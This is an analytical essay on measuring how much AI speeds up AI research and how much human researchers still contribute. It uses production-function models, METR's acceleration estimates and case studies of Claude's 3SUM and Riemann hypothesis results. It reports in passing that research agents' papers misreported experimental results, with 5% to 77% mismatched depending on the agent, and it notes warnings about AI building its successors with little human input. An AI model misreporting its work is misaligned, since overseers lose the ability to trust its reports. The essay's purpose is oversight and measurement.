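Y is research output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of everything else, such as planning, reading and discussing results. Each equals 1 before AI. The exponent β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and it sets how much code matters: 1% more code raises output by about β%. Kwa took β to be 0.5 and assumed, conservatively, that AI helps only with coding. C then rises to 8 while N stays at 1, so

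Y = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

This is uplift in the first sense that Redwood Research listed, as if every researcher worked 2.83 times as fast at everything.

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The constant-elasticity production function, or CES, leaves this open:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y, C, N and β mean the same as before. The new term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another without loss of output. If the time needed to produce a unit of code falls by 1% relative to other work, a researcher who wants the most output for their time will use about σ% more code relative to other work. When σ is very large, code and other work are interchangeable and the formula becomes a weighted sum. When σ is 1, it becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in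 fixed proportions, like nuts and bolts.

Kwa worked out what each elasticity would imply, given that code output had risen eightfold:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

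The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use without other work (σ = 0.5), researchers cut their coding time from 50% to 17%, which leaves much more time for other work. To still produce 8 times as much code, they need to produce about 23 times as much per hour of coding. If code is a good replacement for other work (σ = 2), they spend 83% of their time on it, so a speed-up of 4.8 times is enough. At σ = 0, code can grow only in proportion to other work. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double the amount of code, because other work would at most double if it took up all of a researcher's time.

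This stability is partly luck, because Kwa shows that the effect of σ nearly vanishes when code output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is close to 8. The choice of β matters far more. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 8^0.3 ≈ 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it is 8^0.7 ≈ 4.3. Kwa based β on what people called reasonable when asked, and reports being very unsure of it.

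### How much of the new code counts

AI may also use more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it (95% interval). Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing by it leaves 8 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 4.4 times as much real code, and the uplift falls to 4.4^0.5 ≈ 2.1. The uplift also varies more with the elasticity, because 4.4 is further from e². The CES formula now gives about 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and just under 2 at an elasticity of 2.

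Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. A company could check this by having a model delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does, then comparing how much is left.

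Code that works but is barely useful is a harder problem. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing a project's tasks as a diagram, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one check. Kwa partly corrected for this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that AI speeds up high-stakes work much less. For example, if low-stakes coding became 27 times as fast, high-stakes coding would become only 3 times as fast. This lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, or to between 1.84 and 2.08 after also correcting for wordiness.

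All these calculations assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. They may instead write more code because it has become fun, or because colleagues can see it. Some of the new code also goes into products, which may benefit the company but doesn't speed up research.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and about half of what remains after correcting for that has very little value, Anthropic would have about 2.5 times as much real code and Kwa's formula would give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also thinks the definition of a contributor matters more than Kwa allows. Anthropic counts everyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the average per contributor could change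 because different people are coding.

Kwa settles on about 2.5. For that to be right, either the discounts for wordiness and low value must be fairly small, or AI must help with more than code. For example, if AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Without better data on what the code does, anything from about 1.5 to 3 seems defensible.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

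Faster researchers still need computing power to run their experiments. Kwa allows for this by combining Redwood's exponent of 0.55 for labour, which comes from its researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with one of 0.45 for computing power:

P = L^0.55 × R^0.45

P is the pace of research, L is human labour multiplied by the uplift from AI, and R is computing power for research. Holding R constant gives the pace in the last column:

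| Assumption about the code | Code output | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts | 8 times | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Rush's discounts | 2.5 times | 1.58 | 1.29 |

None of these reaches the doubling in Anthropic's safety rules. Under this formula, a doubling would require an uplift of about 3.5. In April, Anthropic said that the acceleration from AI was well short of a doubling and "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa's uplift of more than 2 is consistent with that statement.

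Progress can become much faster even if AI contributes less than a factor of 2. If computing power for research grew eightfold in two years while the uplift reached 3.5, the pace would be 3.5^0.55 × 8^0.45 ≈ 5.1 times the old one. The uplift would contribute just under a factor of 2 (3.5^0.55), and the rest would come from the added computing power.

### METR's estimate from model improvement

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, starts with how fast the models improve. Its main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the trend in this score since October 2025 with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025.

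The newer trend is 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is wider than the confidence interval, so the choice of analysis adds at least as much uncertainty as the scatter in the scores.

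Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first is clearly a reason to doubt the figure of 1.9.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos was released. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading much harder to defend.

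A one-time jump can easily look like a faster trend. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier trend of about 15. But progress could have stayed at 15 points a year while one unusually large model added 9 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to that year's models, if they were evenly spaced, would then rise by about 28.5 points a year, which is also 1.9 times the earlier rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well, which would still be a real acceleration, but a smaller one.

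Changes in how companies train models could also have made the trend steeper. Epoch AI found that two straight lines best described progress across developers since 2023, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. In the same period, companies also used more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer. Since METR's earlier period covers the months when reasoning models arrived, part of the difference between its two trends may come from this change of method.

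METR judged that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but called the figure very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace from 1 to about 1.7. Outsiders can't check the 80% because the evidence for it is largely redacted. Brinsa reports that METR also calculated an acceleration of 1.97, close to its overall result, from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private risk report.

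These estimates seem to imply a much larger researcher uplift than Kwa's. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from a doubling of progress. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If better algorithms supply two thirds of normal progress and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If they supply half, the figure is 3 times. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power. If the two matter equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because each further improvement is harder to find.

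Under Kwa's first formula, an uplift of 4 to 9 would require 16 to 81 times as much code. Code output may have grown since the spring, and AI may now help with much more than coding. But the gap could also mean that the benchmark trend overstates the acceleration, or that something other than labour caused more of it.

### Computing power as a rival explanation

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the most obvious alternative. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since supported that view. He wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations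 to train. Public estimates of training compute have usually been too high, so an outsider who relied on them would have overestimated the contribution of computing power.

Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which algorithms work. The computing power used for experiments is separate from that used to train the final model, and it could have driven the acceleration even if training runs had not grown.

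*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this argument with Greenblatt's formula. If AI triples what researchers can do, they have three times as many ideas to test, and the company has good reason to triple the computing power for experiments. If it does, research speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add up, labour accounts for 55% of that growth and computing power for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% leaves AI with 44%.

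The share depends on how much computing power the company added. If chips were scarce and computing power grew only by the square root of the uplift, labour would account for about 71% of the combined growth, and AI's share of the acceleration would be about 57%. Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computing power its researchers used for experiments each quarter.

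Even with that figure, the answer would depend on what the company would have done without AI. If it would still have bought all the new chips, research in the example would slow from 3 times the old pace to 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 times without AI. If it would never have bought them, research would fall back to its old pace. Tadepalli's split suits a regulator who wants to know what limiting computing power would achieve, whereas METR's attribution may more accurately describe what triggered the acceleration.

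Algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. A company that measures the method at the larger scale credits its researchers with a fourfold gain, even though most of that gain depends on the larger run. Davidson expects the distortion to be small if companies measure their algorithms every few months, since computing power grows little in that time.

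Kaplan's article also contains a record that could test the benchmark trend. Anthropic published how its pretraining loss has changed over time, a month after OpenAI did the same. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. A company therefore can't lower it by tuning models to benchmarks during reinforcement learning, but the loss also leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. If progress on benchmarks sped up much more than progress on the loss, the acceleration probably came mainly from reinforcement learning.

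### Why records can't settle what happens without people

All of these estimates are about AI uplift. The same records say much less about the human contribution, even with a perfect measure of output. Suppose that research output depends on human labour H and AI labour A, with equal weights:

Y = [0.5 × H^ρ + 0.5 × A^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ measures how easily AI labour can replace human labour. Set H and A both to 1 today, so that Y is also 1, and then reduce the human labour:

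| Elasticity between people and AI | 10% less human work | Half the human work | No human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.729 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0 |

In every row, a 1% cut in human work lowers output by about 0.5%, so today's marginal contribution is the same. After a 10% cut, output differs between rows by no more than 0.003, far too little to detect in any real record of research output. But removing everyone leaves half of the output in the first row, a quarter in the second and none in the last two. A company whose staffing has never changed by more than 10% or 20% has almost no data to distinguish these cases.

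Kwa's elasticities describe how easily code can replace other work, whoever does it, so they don't provide the missing estimate of human contribution. In Kwa's formulas, all output comes from a researcher's time, and AI makes each hour more productive. Setting that time to zero gives zero output whatever the records contain, so the formulas assume that people are essential and can't be used to test whether they are.

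The company could instead try to estimate the elasticity from the growth of AI labour. Suppose the number of people stays the same, agents work 8 times as many hours, and research output rises to 3.66 times its old level. These figures fit an elasticity of 2, which implies that 55% of the new output would remain without people. But an hour of work by a new agent may be worth more than an hour by an old one. If it is worth twice as much, AI labour has grown 16 times, the elasticity that fits is just over 0.9, and no output would remain without people. The estimate therefore depends on how many hours of an old agent's work equal one hour of a new agent's, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

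Constant elasticity is also an assumption. People and AI might replace each other easily when a company has hundreds of researchers and hardly at all when it has three, because those three make the decisions that no agent can. Records from a company with hundreds would then give a high elasticity and a badly wrong forecast of research with no people.

### Headcount, spending and hours

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track three signs of automation: the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power, and the capital share, meaning the part of research spending that goes to equipment and computing instead of people. They consider these relatively easy to collect. Records of how researchers spend their time would take more work but would also be informative. Any of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to how much people contribute.

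A rising headcount may mean that AI has made researchers more valuable, since each can now direct more experiments. It may only mean that revenue has grown, or that the company needs people to supervise agents until the next model arrives. A falling headcount is just as ambiguous, because companies also cut staff when money is short. Breaking the numbers down by job and pay makes them more useful, though only as evidence of marginal contributions. If a company keeps raising its offers to people who choose research directions but stops hiring people who mainly write code, it evidently expects the next research leader to add a lot and the next coder to add little.

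The capital share can rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose a company spends $400 million on research staff and $600 million on computing, for a capital share of 60%. The next year it spends the same on staff and $1.6 billion on computing, and the share rises to 80%. The rise reflects automation if the extra $1 billion paid for agents that now do part of the research, but if it paid for one larger training run, people may be doing the same work as before. A company should therefore report spending on agents, experiments and final training runs separately. The share can also fall while automation advances, if companies compete for a few researchers and pay them far more.

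With that breakdown, spending could give some evidence about the elasticity between people and AI. Suppose a given amount of AI work becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, and the company adjusts its spending to get the most research for its money. In the CES formula, spending on AI labour relative to human labour quadruples if the elasticity is 2, stays the same if it is 1, and halves if it is 0.5. The company still has to know how much the price of equivalent AI work has fallen, so it again faces the problem of comparing old and new agents. It must also have had time to adjust, and firms usually take longer to change their staff than their use of agents.

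Time records would improve Kwa's estimate most directly. Old calendars or logs, if a company has them, could replace the guess that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Time records would also narrow the estimate of the elasticity between code and other work. If Anthropic's researchers still spend about half their time coding, Kwa's table implies a value near 1, and if they spend 17%, it implies about 0.5. Software that tracks which program is open will misclassify some time, because a researcher watching an agent write code may be thinking about the next experiment.

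Time records don't show what researchers' work achieves. If researchers spend 20 hours a week reviewing agents' code, the company would need to link each review to the changes the reviewer rejected, and find out whether those changes would have done harm, to estimate what the reviews contribute.

The most useful records for estimating the effect of removing human researchers come from times when they were away. If agents keep running through a ten-day company holiday, the company can compare their progress with a normal ten days. Suppose they make 80% of the usual progress in the first three days and 30% in the last three. Staff probably left a queue of well-defined jobs that ran out, so the early figure reflects their preparation more than the agents' ability to work alone. The last three days are better evidence of that ability, but only for a short absence.

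## Human work hidden in an AI-only result

An AI-only run can contain human work, such as a queue of jobs that staff leave for agents before a holiday. People also usually write the task statement, build the tools and decide afterwards what to publish.

Outsiders seldom learn how much human work went into an AI-only result. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), public evidence about AI in mathematics favours successes and often omits the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding, the computing used, and how much the literature already contained about the problem.

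### Six places to look

| Human input | How to detect it | What to log | When to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its wording | Have other people word the task, and compare scores | Every draft, its author, and the results the author had seen | If the people who set questions would be absent too |
| The success metric | Hide or replace the scoring rule in some runs | The rule, and the date of every change | As for the question, but always if somebody changed it after seeing results |
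| Tools and agent setup | Repeat some runs with a standard agent | Each change, and the results that prompted it | If people made the change for this project |
| Restarts and nudges | Compare their times with the automatic schedule | The time, the reason and the exact message | Always, unless a rule fixed in advance triggered them |
| Choice among runs | Compare the number of reported runs with the computing bill | Every run, registered before it starts | Always, if a person chose |
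| Final checking | Grade the version saved before the check | Each error found and each change made | If the check changed the result or could have stopped its release |

Whether to count a human input depends on which people are assumed to be absent. If a company wants to know whether agents can replace its junior staff, senior researchers will still choose the questions, so their choice shouldn't be counted. It should be counted if a government asks whether the company could continue its research without any people.

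Choosing and wording a question can be a large part of the work. *First Proof* (2026) presents ten unpublished questions from professional mathematicians' research as a test for AI. It describes proving such statements as the final and best-specified stage of research, after people have understood the question and its framework. It also says that producing the questions took substantial effort.

Anyone could try the first ten questions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers set no rules on method, so a solution could contain any amount of expert help. For the second batch, each system got one attempt and no further interaction. The organisers then released the logs, costs, referee reports and agent code, according to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026). Readers can use that material to check most of the inputs in the table.

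People can also put a lot of work into an agent without intervening in the run that produces the result. The developers of *ProofCouncil* (2026), an agent for open mathematical problems, used feedback from some of its runs to improve it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 117 computer science papers from short topic descriptions and brief guidelines on ideas, experiments and writing, which the team had distilled from human researchers' advice. Tools and guidelines remain after people leave, so a short experiment that removes the people won't show what their earlier work contributes. A longer one might, as new models and problems make the tools and guidelines out of date.

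Restarts and nudges are harder to judge because the same message can matter a lot or not at all. In August 2026, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It failed but found a related new result. Scientific American reports that Claude went through 650 ideas that didn't work, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to "keep going" and "believe in itself". If a timer sending those messages would have worked as well, the people added nothing at that stage. But if they sent encouragement when they saw a promising idea, they were also helping to choose the direction.

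People also contributed after the run. According to Anthropic, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings, and two of the company's mathematicians examined them. Another employee worked with Claude on a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Grading Claude's original write-up separately would show how much these people improved the result.

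### One success in twenty runs

Suppose an agent attempts the same research question 20 times. One run works and scores 80 out of 100, and the other 19 score 20 each. A researcher reads all the results and picks the one that works, but the company reports that no human took part. A team of people and agents scores 85 on the question, so people appear to add only 5 points.

The report is accurate about the successful run, which nobody touched, but wrong about how the company got its answer. To remove the researcher from the process, somebody has to replace the choice with a random draw or let a model choose. Suppose the model approves a working result with probability a and a failed one with probability b, then picks at random from those it approved. Its chance of picking the one that works is

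a × [1 − (1 − b)²⁰] / (20b).

| Who picks the run | Chance of picking the one that works | Expected score | Apparent human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who is always right | 100% | 80 | 5 |
| A good model (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) | 40% | 44 | 41 |
| A weak model (a = 0.76, b = 0.52) | 7% | 24 | 61 |
| Nobody, one run drawn at random | 5% | 23 | 62 |

The figures for the weak model come from an AI reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested on 200 human papers submitted to a leading conference. Judging by its written reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected. Its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, whereas human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. This comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers got in. A failed run may be easier to recognise than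 a rejected conference paper, so a model could do better at this job than the table suggests.

The researcher's choice adds 57 points over a random draw and 36 over the good model. It adds nothing if a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof. In that case the company can fairly describe the whole process as AI-only, provided it reports the cost of all 20 runs.

One success in 20 runs is also weak evidence of what would happen next time. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If the true rate is 5%, another 20 runs have a 36% chance of producing no successes, in which case even a perfect judge couldn't pick one. The company should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of run, on several questions.

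### An AI proof that people improved

Mathematics is a good place to test these distinctions because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which leaves only the question of who contributed what. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of an AI result. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers had built a large body of theory on the assumption that no method could be substantially faster. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps.

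An Anthropic employee had been using an internal model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. The employee asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed this algorithm instead. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input. A person still chose the subject and set the task, but didn't choose the problem Claude solved. We can't estimate how often such a run succeeds because the account doesn't include the number of other sessions that produced no useful result.

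Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened it. They replaced one of Claude's steps with known results and derived a version that can answer queries that aren't given in advance. Claude helped write the paper and check details. After the paper was complete, an internal Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean.

The two researchers' contribution depends on which outcome is measured. Claude had already found the algorithm that disproves the old assumption, so they added nothing to that discovery. They made the paper stronger and more readable, but the record doesn't show how much of that improvement required them. Anthropic could test this by giving Claude its original proof and asking it to simplify and strengthen the argument without help, then having specialists compare the two papers without knowing which is which.

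In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura et al., 2026) presented a different fast algorithm for the same problem. By then, researchers knew that a fast algorithm existed, which is a strong reason to keep looking, so the paper doesn't show that people would soon have found one without Claude.

### Guiding Claude to the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November 2026, involved far more human direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his account. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made a suggestion there that astonished him. The timeline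 in the announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result from OpenAI, so the project also drew on another company's work.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done this alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says more cautiously that the result "seems to have required" human expertise. Both are claims about what would have happened without Alpöge. His account is good evidence that he chose the route Claude took, but not that Claude would have failed to find another route.

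Claude's failure in August gives Marcus's view some support, but that attempt came before the OpenAI result and may have used a different model. A proper comparison would go back to the point just before one of Alpöge's decisive suggestions and let the same model continue alone. If ten such runs all failed, the model's true chance of success could still be as high as 26%. Runs with a different number theorist in charge would show how much depended on Alpöge and how much on having any expert. Anthropic would have to use the model from that time, since later ones may have been trained on the proof.

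Some of the checking also remained human. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, documents four computer checks of the 17-million-line proof, none of which found errors, and provides scripts and a dated log so that others can repeat them. A computer can confirm that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, because otherwise the proof would establish something else. Rubinstein's page therefore explains the formal statements. Checking them takes far less work than reading the proof.

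### Logs that make a comparison possible

Short disclosures are a poor substitute for such records. In *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), the researchers write that they proposed an algebraic approach to ChatGPT, which got the main result "with a little encouragement". Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refutes the same hypothesis and credits the result to a lengthy chat with "only minimal human input". Proposing the algebraic approach takes one sentence but could have decided whether the model succeeded, even though both phrases suggest that people did very little. The researchers who proposed it published their whole chat, so anyone can test this by deleting that sentence and running the model again.

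Standard labels have a similar weakness. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a survey study, defines low human involvement as the AI supplying most of the contribution and initiative while the author supervises loosely. If an AI does nearly everything and an expert checks every line, the work fits neither this definition nor the one for high involvement. Bylines are no better, because companies assign them differently. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs its mathematical results as a company, Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind names its researchers.

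*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) recommends describing the main parts of a proof separately. A lemma that an AI supplied remains an AI contribution even after people verify it, and a mostly AI-written proof may depend on one human correction. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) goes further with a "human-AI dialog report", which lists each point where the research changed direction. Each entry gives the decisive quotation, what the person and the AI each contributed, and what the AI could have done better. The report gives no overall AI share, because a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of code have no common unit.

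Even a perfect report of this kind describes only what happened. In measurement, it is most useful for showing where to run comparisons. If a report lists six changes of direction and people made four of them, a company can restart the project just before each of the four, without the human message. The company should also test some points where the report lists no human influence, in case whoever wrote it missed something.

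### How far back to count

Every AI result also depends on work that people did long before the project began. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, says that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, agrees that an OpenAI model used substantial human mathematics to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry, but he thinks no human should get credit for the solution.

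This disagreement is about credit, and a measurement of human contribution doesn't have to resolve it. If the measurement counted all past human work, removing that work would remove the language model too. The loss would be 100% whether today's researchers made every decision or did nothing, so the figure couldn't help anyone choose what to do. No experiment could check it either, because nobody can train a comparable model without human writing. The same rule would also credit most of a human-only result to earlier generations, because people learn from earlier papers.

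A company can avoid this by fixing a start date, usually the day it completes the task statement. Everything published by then is available to every arm. Human work counts if people did it after that date, or if they did it earlier specifically for the project, such as cleaning a dataset or writing private notes. If people publish something relevant during the run, the log should show whether the agent read it.

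Researchers can still measure how much one piece of past work contributed. In 2023, Vassilevska Williams's student Shyan Akmal wrote up an unsuccessful attempt the two had made to refute some related conjectures. After Claude's algorithm appeared, Vassilevska Williams gave those unpublished notes and the relevant papers to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, without internet access. Both refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and after one more prompt, each found an algorithm that, combined with known results, is enough for 3SUM. Without the notes, each model failed in all three of its attempts to refute the conjectures.

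If the notes had made no difference and two of the eight runs were going to succeed anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the two with the notes is 1 in 28. For so few runs, that is fairly strong evidence that the notes helped. But the prompts benefited from hindsight, because their author already knew which old paper contained the missing piece. As far as anyone knows, the stronger internal model had found its algorithm without the notes, so the human work that was decisive for two models was apparently unnecessary for that one.

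A government might also ask what would happen if people stopped writing new papers. An evaluator could study this by giving agents only the literature up to the model's training cutoff in one group of runs, and adding the human papers published since then in another. The difference in results would show how much the agents rely on recent human work, but not how that reliance would grow after ten years without new human papers.

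### Losses that appear later

Losses that appear only after a trial can be larger than any measured during it. Suppose agents and mixed teams both spend three months improving a training method on small models and reach the same score. In month six, the company tries the agents' method on a large model and finds no benefit, as happened with the best method from Wen and colleagues' agents. If a researcher would have asked for a large-scale test in the second week, removing people delayed the company by more than five months, but the three-month trial showed no loss. People also cling to bad ideas, so any grading after the trial has to cover both groups' methods.

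Errors can do more damage in later projects than in the one where they began. Suppose each undetected wrong result leads to an average of r further wrong results, because other projects build on it. For r below 1, the total for each original error is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

When people check the work, a company might have one original error per 100 results and an r of 0.2, for a total of 1.25 errors. Without people checking, it might have four original errors and an r of 0.8, for a total of 20. A trial that counted only original errors would find three extra errors per 100 results, but the actual increase is about 19. The company can estimate r by planting a known error in a copy of a shared dataset and counting the results that depend on it before a person or an agent reports it.

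Agents have produced errors that could spread in this way. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' papers with the experiment files and found mismatched results in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Kimi Code. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may be more reliable. But some systems already let agents build on each other's reports through a shared server, so an error in one report could spread to others.

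People may also lose skills when AI does the work. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the drop.

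A randomised experiment found a similar problem in learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and they weren't significantly faster. Engineers who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code. Neither study shows how quickly an experienced researcher loses the ability to choose a good experiment.

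Lost skills would also distort the measurements. In the running example, people score 40 alone, AI scores 55 alone and both together score 70. After two years of relying on AI, the same people might score 30 alone and 64 with the same AI. The uplift would rise from 30 points to 34, and the loss from removing people would fall from 15 points to 9. The AI would seem to have improved, although only the people had changed. A company can tell which has changed by keeping the old model for comparison and testing its researchers without AI every year, on new problems of the same difficulty.

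## What developers gain by overstating or understating the need for people

Most evidence about how much researchers at AI companies still contribute comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in the answer. A company may want customers to believe that its agents can replace people, but want regulators to believe that the agents can't do so yet.

### Reasons to play people down

Sales are the most direct reason to understate the need for people. An agent that makes a $200,000-a-year employee 1.5 times as productive is worth up to about $100,000 a year to the employer, while one that can do the whole job is worth up to $200,000. A company can therefore charge more for agents that replace people than for agents that help them, and results from using the agents itself are good advertising. Anthropic's announcement in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code promotes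 a product the company sells, whatever its reason for publishing the figure.

Investors also pay more for a company that can improve its products without hiring many more researchers. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is a risk warning, but investors also learn from it that the company's research may be speeding up enormously.

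Company leaders want their predictions about automated research to come true. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". A company that appears to be ahead can recruit and get the attention of governments more easily, but it may appear to be behind schedule if it reports that people are still essential.

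A company may also warn that AI is taking over research in order to win rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Compliance costs of $10 million a year are 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $100 million. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that it had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

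That exemption answers the charge for start-ups but not for large competitors. Anthropic's (2026) proposals for federal law would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already commits the company to one every three to six months, so the rule would add almost no work for Anthropic but would add work for any rival that publishes less. But Anthropic also proposed that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own benefit would probably have asked for that protection.

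### Reasons to play people up

People who fear losing their jobs or losing control of AI may worry less if they hear that humans still make the important decisions. Anthropic's statement in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment may well have been true, but it was also reassuring. In its June report, however, the company warned that AI might come to build its own successors with little human input. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, the company also argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing development. A company that mainly wanted to calm the public would hardly have published that. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless argued that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

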